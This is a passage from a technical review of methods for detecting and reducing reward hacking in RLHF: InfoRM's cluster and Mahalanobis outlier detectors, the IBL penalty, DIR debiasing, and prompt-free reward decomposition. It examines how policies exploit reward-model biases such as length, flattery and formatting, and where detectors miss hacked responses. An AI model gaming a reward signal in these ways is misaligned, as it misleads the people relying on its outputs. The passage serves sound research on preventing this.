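Suppose a policy writes 100 responses. If 80 form a cluster whose centre is 0.5 from the nearest SFT response, and the other 20 form a cluster whose centre is 6 from the nearest SFT response, CSI is 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 6 = 160. If all 100 were in the first cluster, CSI would be 50. Because CSI is a sum, it grows with the number of responses, so values are comparable only between samples of the same size.

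On Anthropic-Helpful, CSI jumped between 600 and 700 training steps for the policy trained against the standard reward model, then stayed high. It stayed much lower with InfoRM. Miao and colleagues use such jumps to decide when to stop training early. Their rule divides the latest change in CSI by the average of all earlier changes and stops training if the ratio exceeds 10. The rule can't detect a steady drift, because each change then equals the average and the ratio stays at 1. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that CSI reacts with some delay and that computing it requires running the model on test prompts during training.

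Another weakness of the published pseudocode is that it treats every label DBSCAN returns as a cluster. In scikit-learn's implementation, whose syntax the pseudocode resembles, one label marks points that belong to no cluster. Averaging these points could put their "centre" in the middle of the normal responses, even if each point is far away in a different direction. Scattered outliers would then add almost nothing to CSI.

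### Mahalanobis distance and the share of outliers

The extended version replaces clustering with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the average SFT vector relative to the spread of SFT responses in that direction. With μ for the SFT mean and Σ for the covariance matrix,

D(s) = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Suppose SFT responses in a two-dimensional representation have mean (0, 0), with variance 4 along the first axis, 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between the two. A response at (4, 0) then has D² = 16/4 = 4. A response at (0, 2) is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance but has D² = 4/0.25 = 16, because SFT responses rarely vary that much along the second axis.

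If the SFT vectors follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. In two dimensions, the probability that an SFT response lies at least this far out is exp(−D²/2). This p-value is 0.135 for the response at (4, 0) and 0.0003 for the one at (0, 2). The test flags a response when its p-value is below 0.01, which in two dimensions means a D² above 9.21, so it flags only the response at (0, 2). In 128 dimensions the threshold for D² would be about 168, compared with an average of 128 for SFT responses. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses that the test flags, and it should be about 1% for the SFT model itself.

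Miao and colleagues compared three distance measures using Llama2-7B and AlpacaFarm. Mahalanobis distance separated responses labelled as hacked from the rest, but with Euclidean and cosine distance the two groups overlapped heavily or all the responses bunched together. This casts some doubt on CSI, which uses Euclidean distance, although CSI measures distance to the nearest SFT response rather than to the mean.

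MOP's 1% significance level is only approximate. According to two footnotes, the researchers first remap the vectors, which makes hacked responses easier to distinguish, and then discard extreme samples so that the rest look closer to normally distributed. Discarding extremes can shrink the estimated spread. For example, if a filter kept the inner 95% of SFT responses in a two-dimensional space, the variances estimated from them would be 16% too small, and the test would flag 2.1% of ordinary SFT responses instead of 1%. The remapping could also raise or lower this rate.

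During PPO against the standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues used this rise to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. On AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful, the policy stopped early had a higher win rate against the SFT model than either the fully trained policy or one trained with a KL penalty. This is useful evidence because the win rate doesn't depend on the hacking labels. However, any rule that stops training before quality falls would help, so MOP still needs to be compared with simpler rules, such as stopping at a fixed KL divergence. Using MOP also requires training an InfoRM model as the detector, even when another reward model supplies the rewards.

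### The IBL penalty

Information Bottleneck Latent regularisation (IBL) subtracts the distance from the reward during reinforcement learning:

total reward = r(x, y) − γ · D(s)

With γ = 0.1, the two responses in the example lose 0.2 and 0.4 points. Miao and colleagues got the best results at this value. On Llama2-7B and Anthropic-Harmless, MOP still rose when γ was smaller.

A KL penalty depends on how likely the SFT model is to write the exact words of a response, while IBL depends only on where InfoRM's encoder places the response. If a response's vector is typical, IBL adds no extra penalty for wording that the SFT model would almost never use. This gives the policy more freedom, which Miao and colleagues consider IBL's main advantage. The formula penalises each response separately for its distance from the SFT mean, although they call IBL a distribution-level constraint. A policy whose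 responses all had the mean vector would receive no penalty, even though its distribution would have collapsed to a single point.

Miao and colleagues also claim that IBL is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which optimises a policy against the lowest score compatible with the data instead of the best estimate. Their derivation assumes that the score is linear in the representation, θ·s. The comparisons leave some uncertainty about the weights θ, so the true weights lie somewhere in an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂, with a size set by a constant B. The lowest score that any weights in the ellipsoid give to a response is

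θ̂·s − √B · √( sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s )

Measuring s from the SFT mean and replacing √B with an adjustable coefficient gives the IBL penalty.

Several of the assumptions do not hold for InfoRM. The derivation assumes a linear score, but InfoRM computes its score with a small nonlinear network. The derivation also treats all training responses as independent draws from the SFT model, but the comparisons came from Anthropic's datasets, while the SFT models were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so their vectors are not independent. Any part of the vector that depends only on the prompt cancels in the comparison, so the comparisons do not determine its weight, however much that part varies among SFT responses.

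The derivation also treats a policy's lowest plausible average score as equal to the average of its responses' lowest plausible scores, which is not true in general. Suppose half of a policy's responses lie 2 standard deviations from the SFT mean in one direction and half lie 2 standard deviations away in the opposite direction. Their average vector equals the SFT mean, so exact pessimism about the policy's average score imposes no penalty, but IBL subtracts 2γ from every response's score. Even under the linear assumption, IBL is therefore stricter than the pessimistic objective in the derivation.

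In the linear case, a response at distance D can score at most σD above the SFT average, where σ is the standard deviation of SFT responses' scores. The penalty is γD, so the net gain in the direction that raises the score fastest is (σ − γ)D. If σ is 1 and γ is 0.1, the penalty removes a tenth of the gain, and the policy still benefits from moving further in that direction. The penalty removes the incentive to move only in directions that raise the score by less than 0.1 per unit of distance. In practice, the nonlinear scoring network and the range of responses the policy can write also limit its movement, but the linear case gives no reason to expect that IBL bounds exploitation of a large scoring error.

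### Gains over InfoRM alone

With Llama2-7B on Anthropic-Helpful, GPT-4 preferred the IBL policy in 28.2% of comparisons, preferred the policy trained with InfoRM alone in 24.2% and called a tie in 47.6%. If the comparisons are independent, it would take about 1,300 of them for this 4-point margin to exceed two standard errors. The table gives the IBL policy's win and loss percentages for all 16 combinations of base model and test set.

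| Base model | Anthropic-Helpful | Anthropic-Harmless | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 | 28.6 / 27.6 | 41.3 / 18.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 / 19.4 | 42.0 / 20.3 | 30.7 / 23.5 | 45.4 / 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 28.1 | 34.8 / 19.6 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 36.4 / 18.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 / 20.8 | 43.6 / 17.9 | 25.7 / 21.8 | 42.2 / 17.1 |

IBL won more often than it lost in every comparison. Its average margin was about 6 points on each of Anthropic-Helpful and AlpacaFarm, and more than 21 on each of the two safety sets, where InfoRM alone had shown signs of hacking. Miao and colleagues also tested a lower-risk setting, where IBL's margin on Anthropic-Harmless was only 8.7 points. IBL therefore seems to help most where reward hacking would otherwise occur.

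IBL outperforms a KL penalty mainly on helpfulness. Against InfoRM with a KL penalty, the IBL policy won 50.7% to 62.4% of comparisons on Anthropic-Helpful and lost 13.0% to 17.0%, depending on the base model. IBL's lead on Anthropic-Harmless was small, so the KL penalty seems to control hacking nearly as well on harmlessness prompts but to hurt performance much more on helpfulness prompts.

A penalty from the same research group suggests that the gain does not require InfoRM's latent space. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the sum of the activations' absolute values drops across the policy's last layer, averaged over the tokens of a response. They penalised the change in this drop from its value in the SFT model. On Llama3-8B, InfoRM with this penalty beat InfoRM alone by 46% to 17% on Anthropic-Helpful and 60% to 15% on Anthropic-Harmless.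 Both margins are larger than IBL's on the same base model, but they come from separate training runs, which may have had different amounts of hacking to correct.

### Whether an outlier is a hacked response

A p-value below 0.01 means that a response would be unusual for the SFT model, not that it is bad. Reinforcement learning is supposed to change the policy, and a response that is good in a new way could also lie far from the SFT responses. In the linear case, a response that scores 4 standard deviations above the SFT average must have D of at least 4. Its D² is then at least 16, which exceeds the two-dimensional limit of 9.21, so the test flags the response whether it deserves the score or exploits an error.

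The experiments provide some evidence against this worry. In the conference paper, the policy trained with InfoRM won 57.0% of comparisons with the SFT model on Anthropic-Helpful and lost 16.0%, yet the responses that GPT-4 labelled as normal mostly stayed among the SFT responses. So a policy can improve this much without leaving the region. But Miao and colleagues only tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, and this may not hold for policies that improve much further on their SFT models.

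The link between outliers and hacking also depends on GPT-4's labels, which cover only three known symptoms. A fluent answer with an invented citation meets none of the criteria, so GPT-4 would probably label it as normal. Miao and colleagues found that responses labelled the same way also stood out by energy loss in the policy's last layer. This gives the labels some support beyond InfoRM, but it doesn't show how many hacked responses GPT-4 missed or how many good ones it mislabelled.

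Error rates can differ widely between AI judges. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, a Gemini model wrongly flagged 2.2% of benign responses, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3%. If 50 of 1,000 responses are hacked, the first rate produces about 21 false alarms and the second about 335. Neither figure applies directly to the older GPT-4 model that Miao and colleagues used, but the gap shows why a single judge's labels need checking.

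InfoRM may also be unable to detect some hacking. If its encoder places an answer with an invented citation where it places answers with genuine ones, the answer gets the same score and the same distance. CSI, MOP and IBL all miss it, because the detector and the reward model use the same representation. This problem is less severe when InfoRM monitors a policy trained against a different reward model. It also limits what low MOP values can prove about InfoRM and IBL, since InfoRM supplies both the rewards and the test, and IBL directly trains the policy to stay close to the SFT mean. For the ensembles and weight averaging, Miao and colleagues used outliers alone as evidence of hacking, for budget reasons, so that comparison assumes that outliers indicate hacking.

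Neither InfoRM paper gives a false-positive rate for CSI or MOP, although the researchers could estimate one by having people review a sample of flagged and unflagged responses. For *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming tasks, researchers manually reviewed every problem that any detector had flagged and used the results to calculate each detection method's false-positive rate. This kind of review is easier for code, where hidden tests provide additional evidence, but people can also judge whether a chat response is repetitive or needlessly cautious.

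Independent tests of these tools seem scarce. *IR³* (2026), another method for detecting and reducing reward hacking, uses InfoRM as a baseline for reducing hacking, but its detection results are for its own detector. That detector has an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, meaning that it ranks a random hacked response above a random normal one 86% to 91% of the time. An AUROC for Mahalanobis distance, measured with human labels and a policy from another group, would be a much stronger test than the plots published so far.

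## DIR: removing a named bias from the hidden states

Debiasing via Information optimization for RMs (DIR) penalises only information about an attribute that the developer names in advance, whereas InfoRM penalises all information about the input. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Alibaba's Qwen application team, introduces DIR and tests it on response length, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and formatting.

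### The objective and its bounds

Let x be a prompt, y and ȳ two responses, and b an attribute of the pair. For length, b is 1 if the chosen response is longer than the rejected one and 0 otherwise. DIR's objective is to maximise

I(preference; x, y, ȳ) − λ I(preference; b)

where λ sets the price of information about the attribute. Li and colleagues describe the preference in both terms as the reward model's prediction. In the first term, however, it has to mean the annotator's choice, because a model that confidently ranks every pair the wrong way round also makes predictions that carry a lot of information about the pair. The data fix how much the pairs reveal about the annotators' choices, so training can't increase that quantity. It can only raise the lower bound that InfoRM also uses for its label term, and raising this bound means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. The first half of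 DIR is therefore ordinary reward model training.

The second term concerns the model's own prediction, and DIR bounds it from above in two steps. The data processing inequality states that a computation can't add information about anything that its input doesn't already carry. The reward model computes its prediction from the hidden states H of the two responses and has no other access to b, so

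I(prediction; b) ≤ I(H; b)

Removing length from the hidden states therefore keeps it out of the prediction. The objective does not require this, because the reward head could instead ignore any part of the hidden state that encodes length. In the experiments, H is the hidden state of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With a linear head, the score gap depends only on this difference, so the penalty covers everything that affects the prediction.

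Computing I(H; b) would require the true probability of b given the hidden states. *CLUB* (2020) introduced an upper bound, the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, that compares two averages:

CLUB = average of log p(b given H), matched − average of log p(b given H), shuffled

The matched average uses each comparison's own hidden states and attribute. The shuffled average pairs one comparison's hidden states with the attribute of another drawn independently. By definition, the matched average is −H(b given H), where the outer H denotes entropy. Because the logarithm is concave, the shuffled average is at most −H(b). The matched average minus the shuffled average is therefore at least H(b) − H(b given H), which is the mutual information.

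DIR replaces the unknown probability with the output q of a small two-layer classifier that predicts b from the hidden states. Li and colleagues state that the bound holds for any q, but their proof covers only the true probability. If a classifier always outputs 0.5, both averages equal log 0.5, so the estimate is zero however much information about b the hidden states contain.

Training therefore alternates between two updates on each batch:

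1. Train the classifier to guess b from the current hidden states, without changing the reward model.
2. Train the reward model to reduce the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times the CLUB estimate, without changing the classifier.

The classifier's learning rate is 500 times the reward model's, which helps it keep up with changes in the hidden states. On eight GPUs, a DIR training run took 67 minutes, compared with 50 for the standard reward model and 75 for InfoRM.

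### A batch of two pairs

Suppose a batch contains one pair in which the chosen response is longer and one in which it is shorter. The classifier's probability that b = 1 is 0.9 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second.

| | True b | q(b = 1) | log q(b = 1) | log q(b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| Pair 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.223 |

The matched average is (−0.105 − 0.223)/2 = −0.164. Averaging over all four combinations of hidden states and attributes gives −1.060. The estimate is −0.164 + 1.060, or about 0.90 nats. A hidden state can contain at most 0.693 nats of information about a two-valued attribute, so the estimate can't be read as a measurement of that information.

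For an attribute with two values, the estimate reduces to the covariance between b and the classifier's log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). The log-odds here are 2.197 and −1.386, and their covariance with b is again 0.90. Covariance has no upper limit, so the estimate keeps growing as the classifier becomes more confident. It can also be negative. If the classifier gave probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8 instead, the estimate would be −0.90, even though its predictions would identify b just as well once reversed. Mutual information is never negative, so an estimate below zero is not an upper bound on it. The reward model can lower its loss by making the classifier predict wrongly while leaving information about length in the hidden states. The alternating updates counter this, because the classifier then learns the reversed relation.

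### The sign of the printed loss

The paper's equation for the debiasing loss has a minus sign in front of the CLUB estimate, and training minimises the total loss. In the example, the loss as printed is −0.90, while hidden states with no information about length would give zero. Minimising this loss would therefore push the reward model towards encoding more about length.

The printed sign is almost certainly a misprint. The surrounding text describes minimising an upper bound on the information, and in the experiments the correlation between score and length fell as λ rose, whereas the printed sign would make it rise. The equation for the classifier's loss also has a sign problem, since it lacks a minus sign that appears in the pseudocode. Anyone implementing DIR from the paper should add the CLUB estimate to the Bradley-Terry loss and compare the result with the released code.

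### Less reliance on length

For the length experiments, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a reward model on Skywork-Preference-80K-v0.2, a public preference dataset. The chosen responses in this dataset are shorter on average than the rejected ones, at 623 tokens against 707, including the prompt. Even so, the standard reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with response length on RM-Bench. DIR lowered this to 0.468, the lowest of the five reward models compared, but most of the relation remains. Length linearly explains 22% of the variance in DIR's scores, compared with 28% in the standard model's.

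This correlation pools responses to different prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the general level of scores on each prompt, so part of the correlation may reflect which prompts attract long answers. RM-Bench accuracy avoids this problem because it is measured by comparing responses to the same prompt. The longer or more elaborately formatted response is the wrong one in hard pairs and the correct one in easy pairs, while in normal pairs the styles match. The table also includes two earlier methods for length bias, PoE, which adds a second head to predict length, and ALBM, which penalises correlation with length.

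| Reward model | Hard | Normal | Easy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.8 | 72.3 | 89.2 | 68.1 |
| PoE | 44.9 | 73.2 | 88.9 | 69.0 |
| ALBM | 47.9 | 71.5 | 90.3 | 67.4 |
| DIR, λ = 1 | 47.9 | 73.6 | 88.9 | 69.4 |
| DIR, λ = 10 | 64.4 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 70.2 |

ALBM and DIR at λ = 1 have the same hard score to two decimal places, and in both rows the average of the three levels is higher than the stated total. If the total is right, DIR's hard score at λ = 1 should be about 45.5. The levels and totals are consistent for the standard model, PoE and DIR at λ = 10.

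At λ = 10, the gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 46 points to 10, so the reward model relied much less on style. Li and colleagues take the gain of more than 21 points on hard pairs as a sign that the model attends more to content. Normal pairs are a more direct test of that, since style can't help there, and accuracy on them was a point lower than the standard model's. Setting λ to 10 mostly changed which pairs the model gets wrong. At λ = 1, the value used in all the main experiments, accuracy on normal pairs rose by 1.3 points, a small gain in judging content. Li and colleagues chose this value partly because it gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench, which is also one of their test sets.

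### Policies trained against DIR

The next experiment used PPO on 20,000 prompts to train two starting policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, and an SFT model based on Llama-3-8B. The baselines included InfoRM and Skywork-Reward, an open reward model that is the nearest equivalent of standard training. The table gives the average over nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, then the win rate against the starting policy on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, as judged by a large Qwen3 model. Each cell lists the result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first and the SFT model second.

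| Reward model | Benchmark average | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 62.8 / 55.7 | – | 754 / 416 |
| Skywork-Reward | 63.3 / 56.9 | 51.0 / 49.3 | 692 / 401 |
| PoE | 63.1 / 57.9 | 51.2 / 46.7 | 676 / 367 |
| ALBM | 63.9 / 57.7 | 51.9 / 49.7 | 722 / 430 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 / 55.3 | 51.7 / 40.2 | 691 / 352 |
| DIR | 66.2 / 59.3 | 54.3 / 51.9 | 679 / 360 |

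DIR had the best average and the best win rate with both policies, and its responses were about as short as any. But with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the trivia benchmark TriviaQA accounts for 2.6 of the 3.4 points that DIR added to the starting policy's average. The TriviaQA score rose from 32.6% to 55.9%, and other reward models also produced large jumps. PPO on general prompts is unlikely to teach that many facts, so the policy probably learned to answer in a form that the benchmark accepts more often. Without TriviaQA, DIR's gain is 0.9 points. With the SFT model, DIR still gains 3.5 points when TriviaQA is excluded.

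The simplest remedy for length bias is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each token. A penalty of 0.001 points lowered the benchmark average of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 61.4, possibly because it applies equally to padding and to useful explanation.

DIR also did better on two further tests. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions, the DIR policy from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 19.7% against a version of GPT-4 after a statistical correction for length, compared with 13.2% for Skywork-Reward and 11.0% for InfoRM. On MT-Bench, DIR's policies beat their starting models 56% to 57% of the time, while the other win rates ranged from 47% to 54%. MT-Bench has only 80 two-turn questions, so a win rate has a standard error of about 4 points, and DIR's 2.5-point lead over ALBM with the SFT model is well within that.

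InfoRM does far worse here than in Miao and colleagues' papers. On Arena-Hard, its policy lost to the SFT model it started from, with a win rate of only 40.2%, whereas Miao and colleagues' InfoRM policy clearly beat its SFT model on Anthropic-Helpful. The two studies used different base models, training data, prompts and judges. InfoRM's gains therefore don't always carry over to a new setting, but these results don't establish that DIR would beat InfoRM in the setting Miao and colleagues tuned it for.

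Li and colleagues also added the debiasing loss to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Arena-Hard win rates against the starting policy rose from 44.1% to 49.1% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 38.6% to 45.3% with the SFT model. Both were also higher than with a length-controlled version of DPO. For the SFT model, the scores in the paper's table give an average gain of 3.1 points across the nine benchmarks. The paper reports a gain of 6.8 points and an average score of 60.1, but the nine scores average 56.3.

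### Flattery and formatting planted in the data

Length bias occurs naturally in preference data, and nobody knows exactly how much of the relation between length and quality is genuine. Li and colleagues introduced the sycophancy and formatting biases themselves, which makes it easier to measure how well DIR removes them.

The sycophancy experiments used HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons, with the phrase "Yes, you are right" inserted at the start of some responses. They varied the share of the data affected (20%, 40% or 80%) and how often the phrase appeared in the chosen rather than the rejected response (30%, 50% or 70%). Each reward model was then tested on clean pairs and on pairs in which the rejected response began with the phrase. The table shows accuracy on clean pairs, then on pairs with the phrase, for models trained with the phrase in the chosen response 70% of the time.

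| Share of data affected | Standard | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2 → 83.1 | 86.0 → 86.6 | 87.5 → 85.1 |
| 40% | 84.4 → 82.6 | 86.3 → 87.2 | 87.4 → 88.6 |
| 80% | 86.4 → 79.7 | 86.4 → 84.0 | 87.2 → 86.2 |

With 80% of the data affected, the phrase lowered the standard model's score by 6.7 points, InfoRM's by 2.4 and DIR's by 1.0. Naming the bias therefore helped, but InfoRM's general compression removed much of the effect without any information about the phrase. This is consistent with the argument that compression helps when a network can detect quality well enough to make the spurious feature redundant.

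Some of DIR's advantage must come from something other than removing a bias. When the phrase appeared equally often in chosen and rejected responses, it was uncorrelated with the labels, so there was no bias to remove. DIR still raised overall accuracy by 2.6 to 3.1 points over the standard model, and InfoRM raised it by 1.7 to 4.2. A likely reason is that both penalties limit overfitting in general. A control that penalises a random attribute would show how much of DIR's gain depends on naming the right one.

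The test also uses the same phrase as the training data. It shows that a reward model can learn to ignore that phrase, but an optimised policy could find another form of flattery that the classifier never saw.

To test formatting bias, the researchers added a small number of false comparisons to 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback. These labelled a response in bold, or one laid out as a list, as preferred over the same text without formatting. The bold pairs made up only 0.7% of the data and the list pairs 1.4%, yet the standard reward model preferred bold text in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. With DIR the rates were 51.2% and 52.0%, where 50% means no preference. An existing method designed for formatting bias achieved similar rates of 50.5% and 53.0%. The researchers did not include InfoRM in this comparison.

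DIR did better than that method on three of the four RewardBench categories, with 80.1% against 72.8% on difficult chat, but worse on ordinary chat, with 93.0% against 97.2%. In another baseline, removing all the false comparisons before standard training lowered accuracy in every category, by about 6 points on average. Li and colleagues conclude that simple filtering harms the reward model, but losing these examples probably didn't cause such a large drop, because they made up only about 2% of the data and had false labels. Differences between training runs may be large enough to explain the drop, in which case they could also explain part of DIR's lead.

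### Correlation and maximum mean discrepancy

Earlier methods penalise other measures of the relation between score and bias. ALBM and several similar methods use the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It can be zero even when the two are strongly related. For example, three responses might have short, medium and long lengths, coded −1, 0 and 1, and scores of 1, 0 and 1. The correlation is zero, although length determines the score exactly and provides 0.637 nats of information about it.

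The curves researchers find in practice are usually less extreme. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of a reward that rises in proportion to length at first and then levels off. A correlation penalty would respond to such a curve, because score and length still rise together, but it could leave some of the bend.

DIR's use of mutual information would solve this for an attribute recorded in full detail, but for length DIR records only which response is longer. In the example with three lengths, suppose each length is equally common and annotators' preferences are unrelated to length. The score gap between two responses then gives no information about which is longer, so DIR's penalty on a hidden state that carried only this score would be zero. The binary attribute is also the same for a difference of 5 tokens as for one of 500. Li and colleagues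 adopted relative attributes so that one classifier design would work for many kinds of bias, but this choice discards much of the non-linear information about length.

The comparison with ALBM doesn't show whether the CLUB estimate or a correlation penalty is the better measure. ALBM separates the influence of length from the score, then deliberately restores it for prompts where a longer answer serves the user. Its penalty may therefore still have worked, even though its scores correlated more with length on RM-Bench than the standard model's did (0.560 against 0.533). A fair test would change only one part of DIR, replacing the CLUB estimate with a correlation penalty.

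Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between two whole distributions. It looks for the function, within a flexible class, whose average differs most between them. With a kernel k, which measures how similar two scores are, its square is

MMD² = average k(u, u′) + average k(v, v′) − 2 · average k(u, v)

where u and u′ are independent scores from one group and v and v′ from the other. Suppose a reward model gives every short response 0 and every long response 2, and the kernel is k(u, v) = exp(−(u − v)²/2). Similarity within each group is 1 and across the groups 0.135, so MMD² is 1 + 1 − 0.27 = 1.73. If the two groups had identical distributions of scores, it would be zero.

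*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this penalty to make reward models insensitive to spurious variables. It defines the penalty across bins of the spurious variable, such as ranges of length. A model can therefore satisfy the penalty and still rank every pair correctly if good and bad responses are equally common in each bin. Li and colleagues object that the penalty forces chosen and rejected responses to have the same distribution of scores, which would prevent the model from distinguishing them, but the paper does not apply the penalty between those two groups. With a bin for each length, the penalty would also detect the U-shaped relation that both correlation and DIR's binary attribute miss. Li and colleagues left this method out of their experiments because no public code was available, so the two approaches have not been compared.

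### When the bias overlaps with quality

Any penalty on length can also remove something annotators value. DIR avoids part of this problem by listing the chosen response first in every pair. If annotators preferred the longer response 70% of the time and the responses came in random order, even perfect predictions of their choices would carry 0.082 nats of information about which response is longer, and DIR would penalise them. With the chosen response first, scores that favour it by the same margin in every pair carry no information about which response is longer, while scores based only on length always identify the longer one.

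But real annotators are inconsistent, so the protection is only partial. In the earlier example, annotators prefer the more detailed response 80% of the time, and that response is the longer one in five pairs out of six. A reward model that recognises detail perfectly and uses nothing else reduces its Bradley-Terry loss from 0.693 to 0.500, a saving of 0.193. However, the chosen response is longer with probability 5/6 when it is the more detailed one and 1/6 when it is not. The model's hidden states therefore contain 0.160 nats of information about length, and a classifier that has learned these probabilities gives a CLUB estimate of 0.343.

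At λ = 1, the penalty is therefore larger than the saving, and the reward model would achieve a lower total loss by giving every response the same score. Scoring detail in full reduces the total loss only if λ is below about 0.56. The example is deliberately harsh, because real hidden states contain many signs of quality that have little to do with length. The looseness of the CLUB bound also affects the result, since a penalty equal to the true information would have left a small net benefit from scoring detail.

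The experiments at λ = 1 show no such collapse, and accuracy rose in most of them. The correlation with length fell only modestly, which suggests that the penalty removed much less than it could have. At λ = 10, Li and colleagues report a significant drop in RewardBench accuracy, as one would expect if the penalty had begun to remove information about quality. The experiments with planted biases can't test for this problem, because the researchers added the biases independently of response quality, so a reward model can ignore them without losing any information about quality.

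The developer also has to know which bias to remove and label examples of it. A program can count tokens or detect lists, but recognising flattery in ordinary text requires people or another model, and their labelling errors carry over into the classifier. *GUARD*, a workshop paper with a related objective, minimises mutual information between scores and sensitive categories, and relies on experts to define harm categories.

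DIR can penalise several known biases at once, using a separate classifier for each. On HelpSteer3 with 40% of the data affected by the planted phrase, penalising both length and sycophancy raised total accuracy on RM-Bench from 67.3% to 70.0%, and accuracy on normal pairs from 72.8% to 75.1%. This is the paper's clearest sign of better judgement of content. But the penalties also interfered with each other. On pairs whose rejected response began with the phrase, accuracy was 88.6% with the sycophancy penalty alone and 84.4% with both, compared with 82.6% for the standard model.

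None of this covers a bias that nobody has noticed. Optimisation against the reward model tends to find such biases, and a policy that gains no reward from length may exploit another feature instead. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to avoid choosing the attribute in advance. Its method, CausalRM, splits the hidden representation into a causal factor, which it uses to predict preference, and a non-causal factor, from which adversarial training removes anything that predicts the reward. The split depends on what predicts the labels in the training data, and since length also predicts them, it may end up in the causal factor.

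## Separating the part of the score that ignores the prompt

DIR requires developers to name a bias in advance. Those who can't can instead look for preferences that stay the same whatever the prompt. Length, flattery and formatting are often visible in a response without its prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits a reward model's score into a part that depends only on the response and a part that also depends on the prompt, then uses the split to decide which comparisons to train on.

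### Ranking responses without reading the prompt

Suppose the training data contain two comparisons. For "What causes tides?", annotators chose a clear paragraph about the Moon's gravity over a garbled one. For "How do vaccines work?", they chose a clear paragraph about antibodies over a garbled one. A reward model can rank both pairs correctly without using the prompts if it scores clear paragraphs higher, and the Bradley-Terry loss falls as it widens the gaps between scores. If the model then uses this rule to compare two responses to the vaccine question, the clear paragraph about tides and a clumsy but correct sentence about antibodies, it scores the paragraph about tides higher. Nothing in the training data discourages this, because annotators only compared responses to the same prompt.

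Mao and colleagues looked for this failure in QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model. They took comparisons from two of its training datasets, replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset and recalculated the score gaps. The gaps stayed centred near their original values.

This test can exaggerate the problem. Suppose two responses score 5 and 2 with their own prompt, and −5 and −8 with an unrelated one. Both scores fall by 10, so the mismatch clearly affects them, yet the gap between them is still 3. A better test uses a second prompt that reverses which response is right. *Contrast Instructions*, a benchmark from *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023), does this with similar instructions. A standard reward model did only slightly better than random guessing on it.

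More recent reward models do better, though not well. *RMGAP* (2026) used a language model to write a separate prompt for each response. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery fits a request for a legal definition, while a chatty one fits a workshop for teenagers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly. If each pair appears with both prompts, a model that ignored prompts would prefer the same response both times and score 50%. A score of 70% would then mean that the model correctly reverses its preference for at least 40% of pairs, but may prefer the same response under both prompts for up to 60%.

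Reward models can judge mathematical solutions almost as well without seeing the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models that estimate whether a solution is correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions gave an average accuracy of 66.5% on four benchmarks, and 66.1% when the researchers deleted the question from the reward model's input. Without selection, accuracy was 64.4%. However, changing the numbers in the question or replacing it with a different question altered the scores more than deleting it did. The reward models therefore use the question when there is one, but a worked solution probably repeats enough of the problem for them to judge it without the question.

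### Defining the two parts

Mao and colleagues write the score as a sum:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

Here r₁ is the prompt-related reward and r₂ is the prompt-free reward. Since Bradley-Terry training uses only differences between scores, the method splits the score gap between two responses in the same way, into Δr₁ and Δr₂.

To define r₂, Mao and colleagues average preference probabilities over many prompts instead of averaging the response's scores, because a few extreme scores can dominate an average. In their example, the first response scores a million on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while the second scores 0 on those few prompts and 1 on the rest. Their average scores are 1,000 and 0.999, although the second response scores higher on 99.9% of prompts.

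Their criterion compares random preference labels drawn from the model's probabilities. Let W be the label for a pair with its actual prompt, and V the label when the probability is averaged over the prompts that could have produced the pair. Z and U are the labels that Δr₁ and Δr₂ would produce by themselves. The split must satisfy

I(Z; V) = 0 and I(U; V) = I(U; W)

The first condition keeps prompt-free preference out of the prompt-related part. The second keeps information about the prompt out of the prompt-free part, and Mao and colleagues prove that this condition holds whenever r₂ depends only on the response. Both conditions also hold for a useless split in which Δr₁ is infinite and Δr₂ is minus infinity for every pair, so that Z and U never vary. The objective also maximises the entropy of Z to exclude this split.

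The solution is the value of Δr₂ for which

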